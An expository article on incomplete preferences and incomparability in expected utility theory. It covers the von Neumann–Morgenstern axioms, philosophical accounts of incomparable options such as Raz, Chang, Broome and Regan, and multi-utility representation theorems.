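# Incomparability and incomplete preferences in expected utility theory

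## Preferences, lotteries and the completeness axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by deriving utilities from an agent's preferences and a short list of axioms.

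One of those axioms, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options. Many people seem to violate it. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. Such a person has incomplete preferences, and the two careers are incomparable for them. Without completeness, it is no longer obvious whether numbers can represent what an agent wants, how the agent should choose between risky options, or whether others could exploit it. Similar questions arise for a group whose members each have a complete ranking but disagree.

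### Preferences and lotteries

Expected utility theory starts from one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) when it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when it weakly prefers each to the other.

The options are lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and a certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on it. A prize may itself be a lottery. For example, a coin toss between C and a second coin toss for A or B counts in the theory as the same option as 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.5C.

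Expected utility theory uses lotteries to answer the objection that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attributes this objection to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who argued for it early in the twentieth century. Suppose someone prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 10, 2 and 1. On the first set of numbers, a fair coin toss between tea and coffee has an expected utility of 2, the same as cocoa. On the second, it has an expected utility of 5.5, well above cocoa. If choices revealed only order, the instruction to maximise expected utility would therefore have no content. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that preferences between uncertain prospects reveal more than preferences between certain ones, and von Neumann later rediscovered the idea in a simpler form.

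### The axioms and the theorem

In a common modern wording, with A, B and C standing for any lotteries, the four axioms are these.

1. Completeness: the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both. Asked about tea and cocoa, it puts one above the other or holds them level.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The philosopher John Broome's character Maurice breaks this axiom: he would choose Rome over the mountains, home over Rome, and the mountains over home.
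3. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above zero. Someone who prefers tea to cocoa also prefers a coin toss between tea and milk to a coin toss between cocoa and milk.
4. Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then a gamble on A and C is better than B when the chance of A is close enough to 1, and worse than B when it is close enough to 0. Someone who ranks $10 above $5 and $5 above death will take the $10 with some minute risk of death over a safe $5.

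Independence concerns mixtures of chances and would be absurd if applied to mixtures of ingredients. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes satisfy it for different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar in a cup. In a lottery, the agent gets only one of the prizes, so the others cannot make it worse. Continuity can be stated in several ways, which are equivalent if the other three axioms hold.

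Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M respectively give to outcome xᵢ.

The proof starts by setting u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0, where tea is the best outcome and coffee the worst. The utility of cocoa is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between cocoa for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and coffee otherwise. Suppose this is 0.6. If a lottery gives an even chance of cocoa or coffee, then by independence the agent can swap the cocoa for the equally good gamble, which leaves a 0.3 chance of tea and a 0.7 chance of coffee. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.3. Any lottery over the three drinks reduces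 in this way to a gamble between tea and coffee, and the agent prefers the gamble with the larger chance of tea.

So the preferences come first, and the utilities are derived from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking expectations is legitimate. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, care about u, or be indifferent to risk. For example, a person with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it all on a 20 percent chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. If u($0) = 0 and u($10,000) = 1, the refusal shows only that u($1,000) is above 0.2.

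The theorem is also the basis of a well-known argument about rationality, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and preferences that satisfy the axioms rank lotteries by the expected value of some function u. That function is the agent's true utility function, so a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Completeness is one of the axioms in the first premise, so the argument fails for a rational agent if that agent may leave some pairs of options unranked.

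### What the numbers mean

If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. The rescaling changes all expected values from E to aE + b, which preserves their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that any two functions whose expected values represent the same preferences differ only by such a rescaling.

Temperature scales work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. The zero and unit of utility are also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that an agent gets twice as much utility from tea as from cocoa. Ratios of differences don't depend on the scale, so cocoa in the example above always lies 60 percent of the way from coffee to tea.

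This freedom is harmless for a single agent, but it is a serious obstacle to adding up the utilities of different people. Suppose Ann and Bob must spend an evening together, at either a concert or a film.

| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Bob, rescaled (× 10) | 20 | 60 |
| New total | 30 | 64 |

With Bob's original numbers the concert has the higher total, and with the rescaled ones the film does, although Bob's preferences have not changed. If a quiet dinner had utility 4 for him, he was indifferent between the dinner and a coin toss between concert and film, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. After rescaling, the dinner and the coin toss both have utility 40. No choice Bob could make among lotteries would favour one set of numbers over the other. Adding a constant to his utilities would raise both totals equally and leave their order unchanged,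 but it would affect comparisons of how well off he and Ann are. If the constant is 100, Bob seems better off than Ann wherever they go. The preferences of two people, taken separately, do not determine an exchange rate between their utilities, so it has to come from some other source.

### Incomparability and indifference

An agent that strictly prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have no ranking of them at all. A person might describe either condition by saying "I can't decide". We can distinguish the two by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent now prefers it.

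A patient is offered two treatments. Treatment A would give 20 more years of life at 70 percent of full quality, and treatment B would give 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for A and 13.5 for B, but the patient may see no reason to choose by that product and may be unable to rank the two. A third option, A+, is treatment A with one extra month of life. The patient certainly prefers A+ to A, but if they really could not rank A and B, the extra month is unlikely to let them rank A+ and B.

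If the patient were indifferent between A and B, then preferring A+ to A would require them, by transitivity, to prefer A+ to B. A patient who prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B is therefore not indifferent between A and B. The two options are incomparable for the patient, who has what philosophers call a preferential gap between them. A large enough improvement to A could still produce a preference, and the patient might well prefer forty years at 70 percent to B. A gap requires only that some small improvement, or *sweetening*, leaves the options incomparable.

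Therefore, no single utility function can describe this patient's preferences. If incomparable options get the same number, then u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A+), so u(A) = u(A+), although the patient prefers A+ to A. If they get different numbers, the function ranks a pair that the patient does not rank.

### Where the proof uses completeness

Constructing the utility function u first needs completeness to guarantee that there is a best outcome and a worst outcome. Completeness is used again in assuming that, for every intermediate outcome, there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes.

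In the drinks example, the agent prefers cocoa to the gamble when the chance p of tea is 0, and prefers the gamble when p is 1. There is no lowest p at which it prefers the gamble because, by continuity, it would still prefer the gamble at a slightly lower p. For the same reason, there is no highest p at which it prefers cocoa. At least one value of p must therefore fall in neither range. At that value the agent strictly prefers neither option, so by completeness it is indifferent between them. This value of p becomes the utility of cocoa.

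Without completeness, there is still a value of p at which the agent has no strict preference between the gamble and cocoa, but the agent need not be indifferent there. There may be a range of such values, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Within that range, raising the chance of tea from 0.50 to 0.55 improves the gamble without making it better than cocoa. The small-improvement test gives the same result as it did for the patient, and the construction cannot assign cocoa a single utility.

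An agent that can rank every option may still lack an indifference point because its preferences violate continuity. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent that ranks an outcome strictly between two others yet prefers it to every gamble on them. This failure is easy to confuse with incompleteness because some authors state continuity as the claim that an indifference point exists, which already assumes a good part of completeness.

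### Early doubts about the axiom

In the 1953 edition of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes the completeness axiom is appropriate or even convenient, as McCarthy and colleagues report. They also foresaw a possible replacement, a multidimensional utility that assigns each outcome a list of numbers instead of one, but they did not develop the idea.

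The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of incomplete preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents that cannot compare every pair of alternatives. He thought all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a standard for people to aim at. Some comparisons concern far-fetched situations that the person will never face, and some are too complex for any honest judgement. In other cases a person has only rough preferences. Aumann's example is someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, prefers the lottery when those chances are reversed, and declines to name the break-even point in between. Aumann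 did not think it irrational to decline, and he showed that much of the theory holds without completeness. There is still a utility function that agrees with all the agent's strict preferences, though it also orders pairs that the agent leaves unranked.

A person who has to choose will choose, so one might argue that preferences are complete. Whether this argument works depends on what a preference is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes an agent's disposition to choose from its ranking of the options according to its present beliefs and desires. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness follows almost automatically, but they can still violate transitivity, as when a patient would take A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. If preferences are rankings, then choosing a treatment does not show that the patient ranked it at least as high as the other.

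Aumann's doubt is now common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent actually makes but doesn't require the agent to make them. Most decision theorists do keep a weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey: it must be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking any other rule of rationality. The patient's preferences meet this requirement, since B could be ranked above A+, below A, or between the two. Maurice's preferences fail it because they form a cycle, which adding further preferences cannot remove. Under Jeffrey's requirement, the patient need not choose one of the three places for B. Considering all the admissible completions together is close to the idea behind the multi-utility representation, which replaces the single utility function with a set of them.

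## Why two options may be incomparable

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example of incomparable options in 1986. A person could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable.

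Other philosophers share his reaction to the example but explain it differently. Ruth Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Broome holds that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the careers are a borderline case. Donald Regan holds that either one career is better or they are exactly equal, and that we may not know which.

Most of this debate is about which option is better, while the completeness axiom is about preference. A person's preferences can differ from their judgments of what is better, since people sometimes prefer what they think is worse. But someone who judges two careers on their merits and finds no ranking will usually have a preferential gap as well.

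### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Raz called the two careers in his example "incommensurable", a word philosophers have used in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping it for abstract values, such as pleasure and fairness, that no common unit can measure. Particular options, such as two careers, are incomparable when they cannot be ranked.

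Two options can have a clear order even if their values lack a common unit. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is still longer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out. Some philosophers also call two values incommensurable when one trumps the other, meaning that any amount of the first outweighs any amount of the second. In Chang's example, the use of one's limbs trumps the pleasure of eating chocolate. The options are still clearly ranked in such cases, and an agent that followed such a ranking would probably violate continuity, not completeness.

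The inference from incomparable options to incommensurable values is more plausible. If the beauty of music and the good of serving one's fellow citizens had a common unit, one could apparently measure both careers in that unit and compare the totals. So someone who is sure that the careers are incomparable has a reason to doubt that the unit exists.

### Better in what respect?

Chang argues that every comparison must be made in terms of some value, which she calls the covering consideration. One stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but it cannot simply be greater, and she argues that "better" works the same way. Two careers may be incomparable in terms of well-being but comparable in terms of economic security, so calling them incomparable has no definite meaning unless we specify the consideration.

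A comparison can also fail because the consideration does not apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a dream, but this does not make choosing between them hard. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that some supposed cases of incomparability are really cases of noncomparability.

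Raz and James Griffin, among others, think that a bare notion of "value" is enough for a comparison. On this view there could be a master list of values in order of importance, with human life far above good food. Chang replies with the case of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life, because the situation calls for a balance of values. The example is effective against a list that ranks only whole categories, but less so against one that also ranks particular instances, since such a list could put a good meal after 16 hours of work above a 17th hour.

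Decision theory can easily meet Chang's requirement. An agent's preferences rank options with respect to everything the agent cares about, so a preferential gap between careers in law and music is a gap in that respect. The agent may still know which career pays more.

### The small-improvement argument

The debate about value has a counterpart to testing for a gap by slightly improving one option. Chang calls it the small-improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with slightly higher pay. All comparisons are based on the same considerations.

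1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

The first premise rules out "better" and "worse" directly. Ruling out "equally good" requires an unstated assumption that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If A and B were equally good, A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. Broome makes the assumption true by definition. He counts two things as equally good only if neither is better and anything better or worse than one is correspondingly better or worse than the other.

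Nien-he Hsieh avoids the conclusion by using a looser notion of equality. Some values may be "clumpy", sorting options into broad classes whose members count as equally good. The two careers could then be equal even though a small pay rise does not put law ahead. But this kind of equality does not behave like equality between numbers, so it is of little help to someone who wants to give each career a single utility.

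The conclusion establishes incomparability only if we add what Chang calls the trichotomy thesis, the claim that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Raz also accepts this step, by definition, since he calls two options incommensurable when it is false that either is better and false that they are of equal value.

### Parity

Chang accepts the argument's four steps and rejects the trichotomy thesis. She asks us to compare Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them exactly equal seems wrong. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that, between two things so different, a small change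 in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Applying this principle to one sculptor at a time, back up the line, shows that Mozart is comparable with each of them, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between the two artists, a fourth relation must hold.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Someone who believes in incomparability can answer that comparability fails at some point in the series of sculptors, even if nobody can say where. Chang's principle is attractive for any single step, but anyone who already thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable has to reject it for at least one step.

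Griffin and Derek Parfit had earlier suggested that some options are "roughly equal". In Parfit's example, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but this does not imply that the second poet is better than the novelist. One can read rough equality as an imprecise version of ordinary equality, which would leave the trichotomy thesis more or less intact. Chang intends parity as a relation in its own right, though Joshua Gert has argued that it can be defined using the usual three relations.

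Someone who finds careers in law and music on a par still violates completeness, because the axiom requires a weak preference in at least one direction and this person has none. Decision theorists would therefore call the two careers incomparable, although Chang would not.

Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters because only comparable options allow a justified choice. If law and music were incomparable, the person could only pick one arbitrarily, and if many options were like that, reasoning would give little guidance about how to live. This is a reason to hope that incomparability is rare, but not evidence that it is. It is also unclear how much parity improves the person's position. They now know that a positive relation holds between the careers, but that relation favours neither.

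### Vagueness

Broome similarly holds the musical career fixed and arranges possible legal careers in order, from dismal to brilliant. Music is better than the worst legal careers and worse than the best, and somewhere in between, neither seems better. If this is so for only one legal career, Broome counts that career as equal to music. If it is so for several, it may be false that any of them is better than music and also false that music is better than any of them. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy. Alternatively, these claims may be neither true nor false, which he calls soft indeterminacy and which is ordinary vagueness.

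Raz's view requires a hard zone. Broome argues that the zone is soft, relying on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. If the zone were hard, its upper edge would presumably be blurred, so for some legal careers near the edge it would be false that music is better but unsettled whether law is. The principle implies that law is better in those cases, which contradicts the assumption that the matter is unsettled. A hard zone would therefore need sharp edges, and it is difficult to believe that one extra pound of salary marks the exact point where a legal career becomes better than a musical one. The argument's weak point is the collapsing principle, to which critics have offered counterexamples.

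If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument fails because its first and third premises are neither true nor false. The first is that the legal career is not better than the musical one, and the third is that the better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one either. On his view, we hesitate to call either career better because each claim is borderline.

Broome and Griffin both explain incomparability as vagueness, but Broome argues that the choices it affects need not be close or trivial. A vague term can have a very wide borderline, and a person's whole working life may depend on a choice that falls within it. Broome criticises Griffin for suggesting that the zone of incomparability is narrow and unimportant.

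### Unknown rankings

Regan holds that, of any two things specified fully enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value, so he denies that there is a zone at all. On this view, the premises of the small-improvement argument cannot all be true. If law is better or worse than music, the first premise is false. If the two are exactly equal, the better-paid legal career is better than music, and the third premise is false. People accept the first and third premises because comparing whole careers means weighing many considerations at once, and their judgement may easily be off by more than the value of a small pay rise.

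Philosophers who think there is ultimately only one value, such as happiness, have a reason to expect a complete ranking of options. Chang answers that a single value can vary in quality as well as quantity. Pleasure, for instance, includes both the rush of hearing good news and the slow enjoyment of an afternoon on a beach, and it is not clear that the two have a common measure.

A patient who cannot rank two treatments may still know everything relevant about both, which is another difficulty for explaining incomparability as ignorance. The explanation requires a further fact about value that no information about the treatments would reveal. This is at least intelligible if the fact is about which treatment is better. It is harder to accept if the fact is about the patient's preferences, because the patient would have to prefer one treatment without being able to find out which.

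### What small changes can establish

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) analyses the small-improvement argument together with similar arguments. Instead of improving the legal career, these make it slightly worse or change it in a way that leaves the agent indifferent. In each case the agent strictly prefers neither A nor B, and the argument concludes that they are incomparable. Each argument is valid exactly when the agent's preferences among the three options obey the rule in the last column.

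| Small change to A | The agent's preferences | Rule the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, A+ | A+ ≻ A, but not A+ ≻ B | If X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Worsening, A− | A ≻ A−, but not B ≻ A− | If X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Neutral change, A* | A* ~ A, but A* ≻ B or B ≻ A* | If X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ~ Z |

In one example of a neutral change, a music lover has no strict preference between a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She is indifferent between the concerts but strictly prefers the second to the opera, because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If her indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

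All three rules follow from transitivity. An observer who does not assume transitivity can describe the agent's preferences in the career case as complete. On this description, the agent is indifferent between law and music, and between music and better-paid law, but strictly prefers better-paid law to law. There is also a best option, better-paid law, which the agent weakly prefers to both others. The small-improvement argument therefore shows that the agent's preferences are not both complete and transitive, but a further argument is needed to show which property fails. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) makes the same point by starting from completeness and concluding that transitivity fails.

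Van Hees and his co-authors also show that a weaker rule than transitivity, Suzumura consistency, is enough to establish that at least two of the three options are incomparable. The rule forbids a chain of weak preferences leading from X to Y when the agent strictly prefers Y to X. Suppose the agent is indifferent between law and music. The agent then cannot weakly prefer music to better-paid law, because the chain from law through music to better-paid law would conflict with its strict preference for better-paid law over law. The agent does not strictly prefer better-paid law to music either, so those two options are incomparable. If the agent is not indifferent between law and music, then those two are incomparable, since it strictly prefers neither.

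This result suggests that an agent in Raz's example may be better off with a gap in its ranking. If the ranking is complete, the agent's preferences contain a cycle with a strict preference in it, which violates Suzumura consistency. An agent with a gap can satisfy the rule. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that small changes may reveal a problem for rational choice only when the ranking is complete. This conclusion assumes that rational choice requires only Suzumura consistency. Johan Gustafsson disagrees. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he constructs a series of trades meant to exploit an agent that has gaps but no cycle.

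### Why the explanation matters

Incomplete preferences and vague preferences are hard to tell apart by observing an agent's behavior, but they have different consequences for other axioms. The standard argument for transitivity uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept for free. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) claims that this argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate, meaning that it can be unsettled which preference the agent has.

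Suppose an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but does not weakly prefer A to C. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer C to A, so its preferences form a cycle that a trader can try to exploit. If gaps in preferences are permissible, the agent may have no ranking of A and C, so there need not be a cycle. Preferences that are indeterminate but complete do not avoid the cycle in this way. It may be unsettled which of two options the agent prefers, but it is settled that the agent ranks them somehow, so if it does not weakly prefer A to C, it still strictly prefers C to A.

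In his later book, Gustafsson therefore argues for completeness first and uses it as a premise in the argument for transitivity.

### Preference as judgement and as choice

Whether preferences can have gaps at all depends on whether they are mental rankings or, as economists often assume, simply choices.

The economist Michael Mandler argued in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that rationality implies either completeness or transitivity, but not both, depending on what one means by preference. If preference is choice, rationality does not imply transitivity, because someone who has no ranking of careers in law and music can choose in a cycle without any mistake in their judgements. If preference is judgement, transitivity is a reasonable demand, but it is unclear why a person must have a judgement about every pair. An economist could keep only the easy choices, such as $10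 over $5, which would probably be transitive but would leave out many pairs.

Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025) attributes such gaps to the goods themselves. When goods do not simply provide different amounts of the same benefit, a person may hold several views about how to trade them off, and Mandler does not consider this irrational. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, likewise calls completeness "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible".

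### Dispositions to rank

One objection to completeness is that it requires an opinion on every conceivable pair of options, which no finite mind could hold. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Completeness then requires only that an agent have such a disposition for every pair, much as a calculator has a short procedure for adding whatever numbers are entered and doesn't need to store every sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly required only that a person be able to state a preference between any two alternatives when presented with them.

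This is a good answer to Aumann's worry about far-fetched situations that a person will never face, because a person can be disposed to rank two options without ever having thought about them. It is a weaker answer to Raz's example, where the person has already compared the careers, perhaps for months, and still has not ranked them. On Gustafsson's account that person lacks a preference, just as a calculator would lack an answer if it ran its procedure and displayed nothing.

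Gustafsson accepts that such gaps are possible but argues that they are irrational. He first has to show that they differ in practice from indifference, because simply relabelling all the indifferences of an agent that satisfies expected utility theory as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. The difference is that a gap can remain when one option gets slightly worse, so an agent might give up the legal career for the musical one and then give that up for a worse-paid legal career.

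## Representing incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent the preferences of someone who has no ranking between careers in law and music, which no single function can do. Suppose the person assesses careers using two functions, u₁, which gives most weight to income and security, and u₂, which gives most weight to artistic satisfaction. The person weakly prefers one career to another exactly when the first scores at least as high as the second on both u₁ and u₂.

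| Career | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law, L+ | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Law, L | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Music, M | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Clerk, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Law scores higher than music on u₁ and lower on u₂, so L and M are incomparable. The rise in pay adds a point on each scale, so L+ is better than L but still incomparable to M. The other three careers are better than working as a clerk.

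### A single function that respects strict preferences

In 1962, Aumann looked for a single function u whose expected value is higher for lottery p than for lottery q whenever the agent strictly prefers p, and equal for both whenever the agent is indifferent between them. In the example, u₁ + u₂ is such a function. An agent that maximises its expected value never chooses an option when it strictly prefers an available alternative, because that alternative would have a higher expected value.

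The converse of each property is false. L+ has a higher total than M, but the person does not prefer it, and L and M have the same total, but the person is not indifferent between them. If we multiply u₂ by 10 before adding, the totals become 61 for L+, 50 for L and 104 for M. These totals are also consistent with all the person's strict preferences, yet music now has a much higher total than law. Someone who knew only one set of totals could not tell which comparisons came from the person's preferences and which from how the utilities were added.

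Aumann published a correction in 1964 because his Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, as u₁ and u₂ do here, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction, and Aumann published another one-page correction in 2019.

### The multi-utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested giving each outcome a list of numbers, but Aumann wrote that it was "not clear to me how this approach can be worked out". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004, worked it out for lotteries. They replaced the single function with a set U such that, for any lotteries p and q,

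p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This condition runs in both directions, so the set U contains everything there is to know about the agent's preferences, including the gaps.

The theorem applies when the possible prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, as does the set of all sums of money from $0 to $1 million, but the set of all sums with no upper limit does not. A reflexive and transitive preference relation can then be represented by a closed, convex set of continuous utility functions if and only if it satisfies independence and closed continuity. Closed continuity requires that p ≽ q whenever one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second.

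Apart from the slightly stronger form of continuity, these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without completeness.

Gambles show that the pair (u₁, u₂) contains information that the sum u₁ + u₂ loses. Consider a gamble that gives law with probability p and clerical work otherwise. Its expected utility is 10p on u₁ and 4p on u₂, while music scores 4 and 10. Music is always higher on u₂, so it is better than the gamble when 10p ≤ 4, that is, when p is at most 0.4. For any higher p, the gamble is higher on u₁ and the two are incomparable, even when law is certain. Ranking by the sum would instead make music better for every p below 1, since the gamble scores 14p and music scores 14.

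Another example shows why the theorem needs its own version of continuity. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) describe an agent who ranks three prizes as worst, middle and best. Every utility function in the set assigns 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best, but the middle prize can have any utility strictly between them. The middle prize is therefore incomparable to every gamble on the other two. This violates the usual continuity axiom, under which a gamble with a large enough chance of the best prize would be preferred to the middle one, even though the agent does not treat any prize as infinitely more important than another. Without completeness, the different statements of continuity are no longer equivalent.

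### From preferences to a cone

The proof works with differences between lotteries. If we write a lottery over L, M and C as its three probabilities, music for certain is (0, 1, 0), and a 40 percent chance of law with clerical work otherwise is (0.4, 0, 0.6). Exchanging the gamble for music changes the probabilities by (−0.4, 1, −0.6). By independence, an agent that welcomes this exchange must also welcome any other exchange that changes the probabilities by the same amounts, or by a positive multiple of them.

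Dubra and colleagues first show that a common lottery can be removed from both sides of a preference, because their version of independence only covers adding one. Suppose the agent weakly prefers p to q when each makes up half of a mixture with r. Mixing again with p and q preserves the preference and raises the share of p and q in their respective mixtures to two thirds. Repeating this raises the share to four fifths, then eight ninths. By continuity, the preference still holds when the share reaches 1, so the agent weakly prefers p to q.

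The changes that the agent finds at least as good as no change form a convex cone, which contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two members. In the example, the cone is a wedge in a plane because the three probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves two free directions.

The utility functions come from the geometry of the cone. Continuity ensures that the cone is closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. Since the cone is also convex, any change p − q outside it can be separated from it by a flat boundary through zero, by the separating hyperplane theorem. This boundary can be described by one number for each outcome. Multiplying each outcome's change in probability by its number and adding the results gives a total that is zero or more for every change in the cone and negative for p − q. These numbers are a utility function that respects all the agent's weak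 preferences and gives p a lower expected value than q, where the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. The set U contains every utility function for which this total is zero or more for all changes in the cone.

Completeness requires that for every change, either the change or its reverse lies in the cone. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, a closed wedge meets this requirement only if it is a half-plane. A half-plane has a single boundary line, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility function. When the agent's preferences are incomplete, the wedge is narrower, and many lines through its tip leave the whole wedge on one side.

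With infinitely many prizes, the hardest step is proving that the cone is closed, and the proof uses compactness here. Dubra and colleagues also use the set U to show that a function of Aumann's kind always exists under their axioms. They take a sequence of functions that comes arbitrarily close to every member of U, scale the functions down so that their infinite sum converges, and add them up. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, at least one function in the sequence gives p a higher value and none gives it a lower one, so the sum is higher for p.

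### How far the set is unique

A single utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, but sets of utility functions can differ in more ways and still represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets do so exactly when they generate the same larger set by four operations: multiplying functions by non-negative numbers, adding constants, adding functions together, and taking limits.

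In the example, {u₁, u₂} represents the same preferences as {3u₁ + 7, u₂} and as {u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂}. Adding the sum changes nothing, because any option that scores at least as high as another on both u₁ and u₂ also does so on their sum. Removing u₂ from the larger set, which leaves {u₁, u₁ + u₂}, makes law better than music, since law scores higher on u₁ and the two are equal on the sum.

Each function can have its own zero and unit, so comparing a point on u₁ with a point on u₂ is meaningless. For the same reason, u₁ + u₂ represents the person no better than u₁ + 10u₂. The number of functions is also meaningless, since two functions and infinitely many can represent the same preferences, so the pair (u₁, u₂) doesn't imply that the person has two selves.

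Some preferences need an infinite set. Suppose someone prefers more money to less and has no other basis for comparing monetary lotteries. They can rank two lotteries only if, for every sum, one gives at least as high a chance as the other of exceeding it, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. The set that represents these preferences contains every increasing utility function, including both risk-averse and risk-seeking ones.

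### What the agent may choose

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no best option, meaning one that it weakly prefers to all the others. Decision theorists therefore usually require only that the agent choose a maximal option, meaning one to which it strictly prefers no available alternative. If the options are law, music and clerical work, the person may choose law or music. If a better-paid law job becomes available, the original law job is no longer permissible, but music still is. Maximising u₁ + u₂ would select the better-paid law job, which is permissible, but would not identify music as permissible too.

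Maximality can be a lenient standard. Suppose there is also a teaching career, T, which scores 6 on both scales. It scores higher than music on u₁ and higher than better-paid law on u₂, so neither is better than T, and T is maximal. But a coin toss between better-paid law and music has an expected utility of 7.5 on both scales, so teaching is no longer maximal if the person can toss a coin. Oddly, the coin toss is better than teaching even though neither of its possible results is. This conflicts with a principle called Negative Dominance, which requires some prize in the better lottery to be better than some prize in the worse one.

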